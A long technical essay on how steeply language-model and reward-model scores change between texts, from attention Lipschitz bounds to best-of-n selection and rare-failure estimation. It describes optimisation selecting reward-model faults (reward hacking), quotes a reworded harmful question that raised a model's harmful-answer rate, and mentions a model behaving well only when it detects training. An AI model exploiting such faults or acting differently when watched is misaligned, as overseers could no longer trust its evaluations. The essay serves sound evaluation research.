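cos( π(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) )

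agrees with PARITY on every bit string. In its fastest direction, it completes √n/2 cycles per unit of distance, which is about 2.2 for 20 bits. FIRST agrees with −cos(πx₁), which completes half a cycle. More generally, a product of k bits becomes a wave of ordinary frequency √k/2, and no slower single wave agrees with it on all strings. The order of the frequencies is therefore the same as before, but PARITY on 20 bits is now only about 4.5 times as fast as FIRST, instead of 20 times.

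Ordinary frequency matters because many networks learn slow waves first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named this tendency the spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They studied ReLU networks, which apply max(0, x) between layers, so their output consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. In one experiment, they trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

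Part of the explanation is that the waves in a ReLU network's output get weaker as their frequency k rises. With d inputs, their strength falls like 1/k^(d+1) in most directions and at least as fast as 1/k² in the others. The maximum strength at each frequency also depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is limited by the size of the weights. Because training changes the weights gradually, strong high-frequency waves appear late in training.

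The frequency a network needs to fit a signal depends on where the inputs lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed the same signal on flower-shaped curves in the plane and found that networks learned it more easily as the curves gained petals. A curve with many petals moves inward and outward repeatedly, so a function that changes slowly across the plane can still rise and fall many times along the curve.

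An embedding table has a similar effect on text. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "bad", "great" and "awful" lie in that order on a line, and the tokens should get the scores 1, 0, 1 and 0. The network's output then has to fall, rise and fall again. If "great" and "bad" trade places, the output only has to fall once. Training usually adjusts the table together with the other weights, so it can move the embeddings instead of making the output oscillate faster along the line.

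Later research has narrowed the claim about spectral bias. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), researchers first proved the bias for two-layer networks with very many parameters and evenly spread inputs, then extended the proof to uneven inputs. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, likewise describes the theory as explaining certain situations and some architectures. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the kinks in the ReLU activation function weaken the bias.

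*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias favours the main patterns of variation in the dataset, which are only sometimes low frequencies. This version may suit text better, since embedded texts probably don't fill the embedding space evenly. But Rahaman and colleagues did not train transformers or use text, so their experiments alone can't show which functions of strings a transformer will favour.

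### How steep attention can be

In a transformer, the steepness of F depends largely on self-attention. Its output at each position is a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from all positions. The softmax function turns dot products between the vectors into positive weights that add up to 1.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A small case shows why. Let three positions hold the single numbers 0, −r and r, and set the layer's own weights to 1. At the first position, all dot products are 0, so each of the three numbers gets weight 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first number rises slightly above 0, its dot product with r rises and its dot product with −r falls, so weight moves from −r to r. The output then changes at the rate

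2r²/3 + 1/3,

which is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. The farther apart the other two numbers are, the more the output changes when weight moves between them.

Kim and colleagues also designed an alternative that computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products. For any fixed text length, it has a finite constant over all inputs if two of the layer's weight matrices are equal.

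Standard attention has a finite constant if the inputs are bounded, and in practice they are. An embedding table has finitely many rows, so one of them is the longest. Later in the network, normalisation layers rescale the vectors before they reach attention. For n vectors of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n ).

Here A is the matrix that determines the attention weights, V is the matrix that transforms the averaged vectors, and ‖ ‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R are all 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400, so it doubles when the text is four times as long. The bound depends much more strongly on the length of the vectors. Raising only R to 15.5, close to the average that Castin and colleagues measured in one BERT model, increases the bound for 100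 tokens to about 8,300.

Other bounds do not depend on the number of tokens, but they can be very large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates one that grows exponentially with R². With the same matrices, it is about 30 at R = 1 but has more than 200 digits at R = 15.5. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) proves a bound of 6HA²B²N³ for H parallel attention operations on vectors of N numbers, where A limits the inputs and B limits the weights. Even with A = B = 1, this is about 33 billion for a layer of BERT's size.

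Castin and colleagues also measured the steepness of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News. Steepness grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it doubled when a passage became 16 times as long. They also constructed inputs to make attention as steep as possible, placing one vector at the first position and copies of another everywhere else. Here steepness grew like √n, so it quadrupled for the same 16-fold increase in tokens. In the BERT models, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text, so vector length alone doesn't explain the faster growth.

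Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Its steepness on real text could grow faster than √n, seemingly because its vectors were longer in longer passages, so R in the bound grew with n.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that includes a factor for how strongly the attention weights respond to changes in the dot products. This factor reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens have half the weight each. It falls to about 0.04 when one token has 98% of the weight and another has 2%, and to 0.01 when 100 tokens share the weight equally. The bound can grow faster with sequence length than that of Castin and colleagues, but it was more precise in tests on an image transformer. Yudin and colleagues did not test it on text.

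If attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, so does the whole transformer. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) makes this argument layer by layer for word embeddings of bounded length. Each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer with constant L multiplies the overall constant by at most 1 + L. For twelve layers, the bound is 2¹², or 4,096, if each L is 1, and about 3 trillion if each L is 10.

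### The space between tokens

A bound on F over embedding space also holds for texts, because any two texts of the same length are two points in that space. A bound that holds for texts may not hold for the whole space, since F may be steep only at points that match no text.

For example, cos(πx) and cos(101πx) both equal 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. They are therefore the same function of a single bit, but between 0 and 1 the steepest slope of the first is about 3 and that of the second is about 317.

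Trained networks can also agree on the data and differ elsewhere. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to classify points on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Both were almost always right on the curve, but they gave very different answers in the rest of the plane. Texts fill even less of the embedding space than the curve fills of the plane, because they are isolated points.

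The gradient at a text can also understate how much the function changes between texts. The wave that agrees with PARITY has a gradient of 0 at every bit string, because each string lies at a peak or a trough. Flipping any one bit reverses the output, but the function would look flat in a test that measured only the gradient at bit strings.

A certified radius can also be too small to reach any other token. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4,096, the radius is about 0.0005. If the nearest other token to "good" is "great", at a distance of 0.6, the certificate for "The film is good" is correct but doesn't cover any replacement of "good".

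The radius has to exceed 0.6 to cover "great". Above 0.7, it also covers "bad", and the certificate then proves that the classifier misses a jump. Only radii between 0.6 and 0.7 are useful here, and no radius would be useful if "bad" were closer to "good" than "great" is.

### Changing the table without changing the model

Embedding distances also depend on choices that don't affect the scores. Suppose the first step after the lookup is a linear layer. If we multiply every embedding by 10 and divide that layer's weights by 10, the scores stay the same, but the slopes for "great" and "bad" fall from 0.03 and 1.14 to 0.003 and 0.114.

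This change doesn't affect the ratio between slopes, but stretching a single direction does. Suppose that "good" and "bad" differ only along one axis of the embedding space, while "good" and "great" differ only along another. We can stretch the first axis by a factor of 100 and have the linear layer undo the stretch. The distance from "good" to "bad" grows to 70, and the slope for "bad" falls to about 0.011, a third of the slope for "great". The model still gives every text the same score, but the ranking of the two replacements by slope has reversed.

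Some models discard part of the distance between embeddings before attention. Castin and colleagues point out that RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, removes the length of each vector. Doubling a token's embedding therefore moves it without changing the output of attention.

A slope in embedding space is therefore specific to one model and its embedding table. It can help compare two texts under that model, but comparing different models requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the result.

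### What the gradient is good for

The main advantage of this definition is that gradients are cheap. Running the model once forward and once backward gives the slopes at all positions. The predicted effect of replacing token t with token u at position i is then

(gradient at position i) · ( e(u) − e(t) ).

For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives a prediction for all 999,980 substitutions. With 768 numbers per embedding, the extra work is about 768 million multiplications, far less than running a large model on every changed text. The predictions assume that F is nearly straight between the two tokens, so they can be badly wrong, as they would be for the wave that agrees with PARITY. A practical search would use them to choose perhaps a hundred promising substitutions and then score those texts directly. The result would be the difference in score between two real texts,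 which doesn't depend on the scale of the embedding table.

Finding the steepest point of F is harder. Luo and colleagues describe a numerical method that follows the gradient uphill to find ever steeper points. The steepest point it finds gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the search can end far from any text. Castin and colleagues found that this kind of search worked poorly for attention, so they constructed their worst-case vectors by hand.

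Gradients can also be used to control steepness during training. Yudin and colleagues added a penalty based on the factor for attention weights in their bound, which made image classifiers more robust to deliberately altered images. A stricter method is to divide each attention layer by an upper bound on its constant, as LipsLev does with its own layers. Castin and colleagues warn against using a bound that covers texts of every length for this, because the layer would lose most of its expressive power on short texts.

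## Distance between internal representations

After the embedding lookup, a transformer passes the token vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. The representation of a text x at a given layer, written h(x), is a single activation vector that represents the whole text. In models where each vector depends only on the current and earlier tokens, h(x) is usually the vector at the last token, since it is the only one that depends on the whole text. In BERT, each vector can depend on tokens in both directions, and a special token is added at the start of the text for this purpose. Some methods instead average the vectors at all positions.

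A representation has the same number of entries for every text, for example 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. So texts of different lengths need no padding, and inserting "Honestly" at the start of a text no longer counts as a change at every position.

The Euclidean distance between the representations of two texts s and t is |h(s) − h(t)|. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2(1 − cosine), so a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28.

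### Why a reward model is smooth in its own last layer

To build a standard reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and add a linear head. The score is then

score(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the last token's vector in the final layer, and w and b are learned. The difference between two scores is w · (h(s) − h(t)), and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Therefore

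|score(s) − score(t)| ≤ |w| · |h(s) − h(t)|,

with equality when the two representations differ exactly along w. Over the whole representation space, the Lipschitz constant of the head equals the norm of w. Over actual texts it can be smaller, since perhaps no two texts differ in exactly that direction.

This holds however inaccurate the model's scores are. Suppose the norm of w is 0.5, and the response "Sure! The capital of Peru is Lima." scores 2 points more than the same response with a full stop after "Sure". This false jump has a slope of 2 per edit, but its slope in the last layer is at most 0.5, because the two representations must be at least 4 apart to produce it.

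Even a one-string function passes this test if the earlier layers place the special string far from all others. The score also has no high frequencies in this space, because it increases linearly along w. If the earlier layers compute PARITY and store the result in one entry of h, the head only has to read that entry.

All the steepness is therefore in the map from text to the representation h. Pretraining may help for a related reason. Hahn and colleagues suggest that it provides representations from which low-sensitivity functions can extract the answer.

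Some reward models have no linear head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares standard reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under a reference model. This score sums contributions from every token of the response, so it is not a linear function of one vector, and the bound does not apply.

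### The choice of layer

The same model can look much steeper when measured from an earlier layer, because the rest of the network lies between that layer's representation and the score. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the final layer. Over these distances, a score difference of 1 would give slopes of 1,000, about 8 and 1.6. The closest pair of prompts may not be the same in each layer.

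The distance between two texts depends on the layer and on which internal vectors one compares. *TIDE* (2026) found that the representations of sentences differing in a single token stayed close together until the last few layers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For numbers, they were still close in the final layer. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that similar tokens often overlap in the deeper layers of a Llama model, but it examined the vectors that attention averages, while *TIDE* examined hidden states.

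Distances can also change when the model's behaviour probably changes little. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of Phi-4-mini in 8 bits instead of 32, the smallest distance in the final layer rose from 8.8 to 21.0. Dividing the same score difference by the larger distance would give a slope less than half as steep.

### When the head cannot follow the target

The inequality that makes every reward model smooth also limits how far apart its head can score two texts. If their representations are d apart, a score difference of D requires the norm of w to be at least D/d. Suppose a correct and an incorrect answer have representations 0.05 apart and target scores that differ by 1. The target is then sharp in this space, and matching it requires a norm of at least 20. With a norm of 2, the model's scores can differ by at most 0.1, so by the (D − Kd)/2 bound the model is off by at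 least 0.45 on one of the answers.

Razin and colleagues define the smallest-norm head that scores every preferred response in a training set at least 1 point above the rejected one. Its norm is at least 1 divided by the smallest distance between the representations of the two responses in any pair, so one very close pair forces a large norm.

A linear head is equally steep everywhere, so a large norm can amplify irrelevant differences. If w has norm 20, the head multiplies every difference along w by 20, including differences in tone or punctuation that happen to lie in that direction. This is not a problem if nothing irrelevant varies along w.

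*TIDE* applies a similar argument to the feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately. Such a layer needs a large Lipschitz constant to separate two close representations, and *TIDE* concludes that this would destabilise other inputs. This conclusion is less certain than it is for a linear head, because a nonlinear layer could be steep near that pair and flat elsewhere.

Training makes close pairs harder still. Let p be the probability that a reward model assigns to the correct preference. If the representations stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes w by

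η(1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻),

where η is the step size, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and the rejected response. The difference between their scores therefore grows by η(1 − p)|h⁺ − h⁻|². With the same error, a pair that is 0.1 apart gains 100 times less from a step than a pair that is 1 apart.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied complete reward models, where the representations also change during training. Among pairs of responses with nearly the same error, they found that training updates were larger when the representations were farther apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the distances were smallest and the updates weakest for reasoning pairs, which might consist of a working program and a nearly identical one with a bug.

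As a remedy, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's contribution to training by the distance between its two representations. They also had to multiply each contribution by a running average of the distances, because the scale of the representations drifted during training. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 67.1% to 74.6%. In the one setting where they tried cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, the gain disappeared. They expected this because the head responds to the Euclidean difference.

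### Negation and swapped roles

Several studies have found texts with different meanings but similar representations, mostly in sentence encoders, models trained to turn a text into one vector. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase. In eight of nine encoders, the headline had a higher cosine similarity to its negation than to the paraphrase. In one of these, the similarities were 0.94 and 0.82. In the ninth encoder, both were 0.95.

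That example is more extreme than the average. Cao also negated sentences from a large collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. In pairs rated very similar, the paraphrase was closer than the negation to the original sentence 77% of the time, on average across encoders. In pairs rated only roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check meant to flag a rewritten instruction as changed in meaning if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. Replacing "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96. Changes in quantity and from "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect, which suggests that such a check would also miss the difference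 between a dose of 5 mg and one of 50 mg.

Much of this is due to shared words. In Frias's texts, a reversal shared about 72% of its tokens with the original, and a faithful restatement about 6%. With this difference in overlap, the reversal moved the representation less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When Frias held the overlap constant, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Under this control, the two best encoders ranked a restatement above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time (chance is 50%). These percentages are rough because there were only ten text pairs per condition, but they show that encoders' representations reflect reversals.

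*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' internal representations of sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with those of a version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer") and a passive version with the same meaning. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped version was closer to the original than the passive version was, across layers. People rated the passive version as more similar to the original.

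The swapped sentence has the same words as the original, so word overlap may explain part of this result too. The models are also older, have at most 8 billion parameters, and were not trained on human preferences. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues found little information about who acted on whom in the hidden activations, but some of BERT's attention heads (parallel attention operations within a layer) did distinguish these roles.

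A reward model can still detect the jump when the cosine is high. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in text encoders from models that match captions with images, adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. For vectors of length 1, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, yet a head aligned with the shift needs a norm of only about 3.2 (1/0.31) to produce a score difference of 1.

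If "not" always added the same vector v, the head would add w · v to every score. But "not" should lower the score of "a good film" and raise that of "a bad film", and no head can do both, however large its norm, so the earlier layers have to combine "not" with the word it modifies.

### Different prompts have different representations

Two texts can have close representations without the model losing the difference between them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right architecture of most current language models, is almost surely injective. This means that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, different inputs always have different outputs.

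The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' representations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic if the activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case, so random weights almost surely separate them. There are finitely many prompts up to any maximum length, so random weights almost surely separate every pair at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot map a set with positive volume into one with zero volume, so the result still holds after training.

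One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. In tests on trained models with 100,000 prompts, none of the about 5 billion pairs of prompts had equal representations.

The theorem does not establish how far apart the representations are. Similarly, two random numbers between 0 and 1 almost surely differ, but about one pair in 500,000 differs by less than a millionth.

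It does imply that every target, even PARITY, is some function of h. How steep that function must be depends on the distances between representations. For the 100,000 prompts in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, any labelling with 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/0.620, or about 1.6. By the McShane–Whitney theorem, some function on the whole space matches those labels and is no steeper. That function is generally not linear, because a linear head on 4,096 numbers cannot fit every possible labelling of 100,000 prompts. The prompts were a random mixture of web text, encyclopedia articles and code, and pairs that differ only by a "not" may be closer together.

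Computers also round numbers, which the theorem leaves out. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, some pairs of different sequences have final representations that get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer. Beyond some length, the difference is smaller than the computer's precision. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), this result covers only sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token. The 2025 paper proves continuity for decoder-only transformers more generally. Both papers' results are compatible with the theorem, because the distance can be positive for every pair and still have no positive lower bound over all lengths.

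### Frequency on a graph of representations

Representations also provide a notion of frequency. Take a sample of texts, link each one to its nearest neighbours in representation space, and give closer neighbours a larger weight, such as e^(−d²) for a distance of d. The roughness of a function f on these texts is

Σ (weight of the link between s and t) · (f(s) − f(t))²,

summed over all links. The four-text example used this sum with every weight equal to 1.

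The graph Laplacian is the matrix L for which fᵀLf equals this sum. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one text's links, and each other entry is minus the weight of the link between two texts. The eigenvectors of L are patterns that L only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue, and they play the role of waves. When an eigenvector is scaled to length 1, its eigenvalue equals its roughness. The eigenvalue is 0 for a constant pattern and grows as the pattern changes more between close neighbours.

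Frequency on bit strings is the special case in which all strings that differ in one bit are linked with weight 1. A product of k bits has the opposite sign at exactly k neighbours of each string, so L multiplies it by 2k, twice its frequency. For functions with outputs of −1 and 1, the roughness is 2 · 2ⁿ times the average sensitivity. AND on two bits has an average sensitivity of 1, so the formula gives a roughness of 8. A direct count agrees, because two of the four links join different outputs and each contributes 2² = 4. With V tokens instead of two bit values, the eigenvalue is V times the number of interacting positions, which agrees with the Efron–Stein decomposition.

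A graph of representations depends on the sample, unlike the graph of all bit strings. Adding texts changes the nearest neighbours, which changes the frequencies.

On such a graph, a missed jump adds to the target's roughness. At a cosine of 0.96, the two instructions about the study drug are 0.28 apart, so their link has a weight of 0.92. If the correct labels are 1 and −1, the link adds 3.7 to the target's roughness, but it adds nothing for a model that scores both instructions the same. A false jump adds almost nothing to roughness if the representations come from the reward model itself. The two responses about Peru are at least 4 apart in those representations, so a link between them has a weight of at most about one ten-millionth, and a nearest-neighbour graph would probably leave it out.

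### Should the model supply its own distance?

Representation distance is appealing mainly because it can track meaning when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases. The standard models, which apply a linear head to the representation, ranked all the paraphrases correctly. The implicit models, which depend more on the specific tokens, ranked about 2% correctly. This advantage has limits, because the standard models also lost accuracy on ordinary chat data when the responses were reworded or translated.

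A distance computed from a reward model's own representations depends on the model being tested. If the model wrongly treats an exclamation mark as important, its representations of a text with and without the mark move apart, so the unjustified jump in reward looks small relative to the distance. An independent encoder avoids this problem because its distances don't depend on the reward model. It also allows different reward models to be compared on one scale.

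The table compares two score changes of 2 points, one false and one correct. It assumes that the encoder places the two responses about Peru 0.05 apart and that the norm of w is 0.5.

| Distance | Slope of the false jump ("Sure." to "Sure!") | Slope of the correct jump ("Withhold" to "Administer") |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 2 | 2 |
| Reward model's own last layer | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Independent encoder | 40 | 7.1 |

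Only the encoder's distances make the false jump steeper than the correct one, but for a different pair of sentences the correct jump would be steeper. In one encoder, the paraphrase of the polar bear headline had a cosine of 0.82 with the original, which corresponds to a distance of 0.6. A false jump of 2 points between those sentences would have a slope of 3.3, less than half that of the correct jump. Using an independent encoder therefore replaces the reward model's errors with the encoder's own.

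A better encoder may not solve this. When Frias replaced the encoder in the safety check with the best one from the audit, the check did no better than guessing on separately written texts. Frias also fitted a rule that combines cosine similarity with word overlap and tested it on two other sets of texts. It scored 0.75 on the first set, where guessing gives 0.5, but 0.53 on the second, which came from a different writing session.

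Cao keeps the encoders unchanged and modifies the distance, giving more weight to the vector entries that respond to negation. With the new weights, the encoders recognised negation better. Cao recommends these weights only for tasks that depend on negation, and the original ones for tasks such as finding texts on the same topic. The new weights come from examples of paraphrases and negations, so the distance already includes information about the correct answers.

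## Average and worst-case sensitivity for rare failures

Once we have chosen a distance, we can measure how steeply a model's score changes between any two texts. To describe the whole model, we combine these measurements, usually by taking their average or maximum. The two can be very different when failures are rare. For example, the one-string function has the highest possible maximum sensitivity but an average close to zero.

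An average also depends on how often each text occurs, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of distance.

### Two faults under different distributions

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses between 0 and 1 but gives a 2 to any response that contains the meaningless token "zq7x". A second reward model makes the same mistake with responses that contain "I hope this helps". The table shows how often each mistake occurs, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one token per word. The rates for chatbot responses are invented.

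| Source of the responses | Contain "zq7x" | Contain "I hope this helps" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random strings of 20 tokens | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 370 quadrillion |
| Chatbot responses | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Highest-scoring of 1,000 chatbot responses | 1 in 1,000 | nearly all |
| Highest-scoring of 10 million chatbot responses | nearly all | nearly all |

A test on uniformly random strings would soon find the first fault but never the second, although the second is 20,000 times as common in chatbot responses. Boolean average sensitivity uses uniformly random strings, while Hahn and colleagues weight replacements by how plausible they are in natural text. Neither choice matches the last two rows, where the reward model selects the responses, so its mistakes determine which texts are common.

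### What a clean test shows

If a failure has probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so if 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

Those 10,000 tests will miss a failure with probability one in a million 99% of the time. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. But in 64 million samples, we would expect this failure to occur 64 times.

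Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark results hide differences in failure rates. Reliabilities of 99.9% and 99.999% may look alike, but over a million queries the first means 1,000 failures and the second means 10. Supporting a claim of 99.999% takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

An expected count of one does not make a failure certain. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It fails once a day on average, but the probability of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. (A footnote in the paper treats the two numbers as equal, which is a good approximation only when the expected count is far below 1.)

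### How best-of-n changes the distribution

The bound from a clean test applies only if later texts come from the same distribution as the tests. Best-of-n selection breaks this condition. It generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A response with "zq7x" wins whenever it is among the n, because no ordinary response scores above 1. The probability of a faulty result is therefore

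1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the probability that a single response has the fault. If p is one in a million, the result is 0.0064% for n = 64 and 63% for n = 1,000,000.

Even a rate of 0.0064% produces many faulty responses over enough prompts. Sampling 64 responses for each of a million prompts gives 64 million samples, about 64 of which have the fault. Best-of-64 returns nearly all of these faulty samples, while a system that generated one response per prompt would return about one.

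Best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of a text by at most n, because a text can win only if it is among the n draws. A probability bound of 0.0003 for the original responses therefore becomes a bound of about 0.02 under best-of-64. Once n exceeds about 3,300, the bound is above 1 and no longer gives any information.

The reward model's average sensitivity depends on which responses are averaged, even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose a fault affects a single 20-token response, which the chatbot gives one time in a million, and changing any of its tokens removes the fault, so the sensitivity there is 20. If sensitivity averages 0.5 elsewhere, the average over all chatbot responses is 0.50002. Over the winners of best-of-1,000,000, it is about 12.8, assuming the other winners still average 0.5.

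Training a chatbot to get high scores shifts the distribution in a different way. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a general formula for the best trade-off between score and penalty. It makes the probability of each text x proportional to

p(x) · e^(r(x)/T),

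where p(x) is the starting probability, r(x) is the score and T is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that responses with "zq7x" score 2 and all others 0.5. The faulty responses, originally one in a million, then make up 77% of the distribution at T = 0.1 and 2% at T = 0.15.

The height of the false jump matters here. If faulty responses scored 1.25 instead of 2, their share at T = 0.1 would be only about 0.2%. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so it would still select them every time. The formula describes an ideal optimum, but actual training uses sampled responses, which may never include a fault this rare.

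### Why a low average gives no worst-case guarantee

The argument has five premises:

1. An average weights each text by its probability.
2. Texts with a total probability of p can therefore add at most pM to the average, where M is the largest possible sensitivity. If p is one in a million and M is 20, they add at most 0.00002.
3. Measuring the average on 10,000 sampled texts gives a typical error of about 0.01, if the sensitivities have a standard deviation of 1.
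4. The measured average therefore can't distinguish a model with such a fault from one without it.
5. Users, attackers or an optimiser can make the faulty texts common without changing the model.

A model with low measured average sensitivity may therefore be as sensitive as possible on most of the texts it receives in use.

The first four premises are arithmetic, so any disagreement must be about the fifth. If the distribution can change only a little, a low average sensitivity gives some protection. When the average is 0.5, at most 0.5/20 = 2.5% of texts can have a sensitivity of 20, since a larger share would push the average above 0.5. Best-of-4 can at most quadruple this share, to 10%. For best-of-64, the same calculation gives 160%, so the average no longer limits the share.

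Wu and Hilton give two reasons to expect the fifth premise to hold. A model may process far more inputs in use than in training, and the inputs may change, by accident or because an attacker chooses them. They also discuss a harder case, in which a model detects signs that it is in training and behaves well only then. A test would then need a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in use.

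### Why the maximum is no better

Using the maximum sensitivity instead of the average has an equally serious problem, because it gives a perfect classifier of medical claims the same score as one with a hidden fault. Every useful classifier has to change its label somewhere, so its global Lipschitz constant under edit distance is 1.

The objection holds for the model's maximum steepness but not for its maximum error, the largest difference between the model and the target, which is zero for a perfect classifier. But computing the maximum error requires the correct label for every text. Any trained model is also probably badly wrong on at least one possible string, so in practice the maximum error would be close to its upper limit for every model. It would not distinguish a fault that users encounter daily from one that nobody will ever encounter.

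### Quantiles, profiles and neighbourhoods

A quantile is a compromise between the average and the maximum. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the value that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The equivalent for sensitivity would be the level that only one text in n exceeds. This measure misses a fault that affects one text in a million if n is 10,000, but the fault determines the result if n is 10 million. So n has to reflect how many texts the model will process and how strongly an optimiser will select among them.

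The sensitivity profile gives the average, the maximum and every quantile, so it keeps more information than any one of them. For example, the special string of the one-string function has its own entry in the profile, even if it adds very little to the average. Kövér and colleagues count all strings of a given length equally, but for text we could weight each string by its probability. A profile estimated from n samples would still miss most sensitivity levels with a probability below 1/n.

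We can also fix a text and measure how likely a random edit to it is to cause a failure. If we allow only edits that should preserve the correct label, this measure doesn't penalise a classifier for changing its prediction when the correct label changes.

Rare faults can also be hard to find within a neighbourhood. As with the "refund" filter, only 41 of the roughly two million neighbours of a 20-token response contain "zq7x", so 10,000 random edits miss the fault 82% of the time. Scoring every neighbour would find it.

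Angell and colleagues measured how much the risk varies among texts that mean nearly the same thing. They took 309 harmful questions, had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer for every version. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

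This was the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, so typical changes are smaller. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. How sharp such a change looks depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, since the probability rises by only 0.19 but grows by a factor of about 200,000. Testing only the original wording would give little idea of the risk.

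### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

Wu and Hilton call estimating such rates low-probability estimation. They tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as Spanish text and Python code. Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, and most of its tokens were drawn independently at random. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

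The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Up to 256 target tokens were then chosen with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to give a useful estimate.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common, then weight each hit to correct for this. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a hit.

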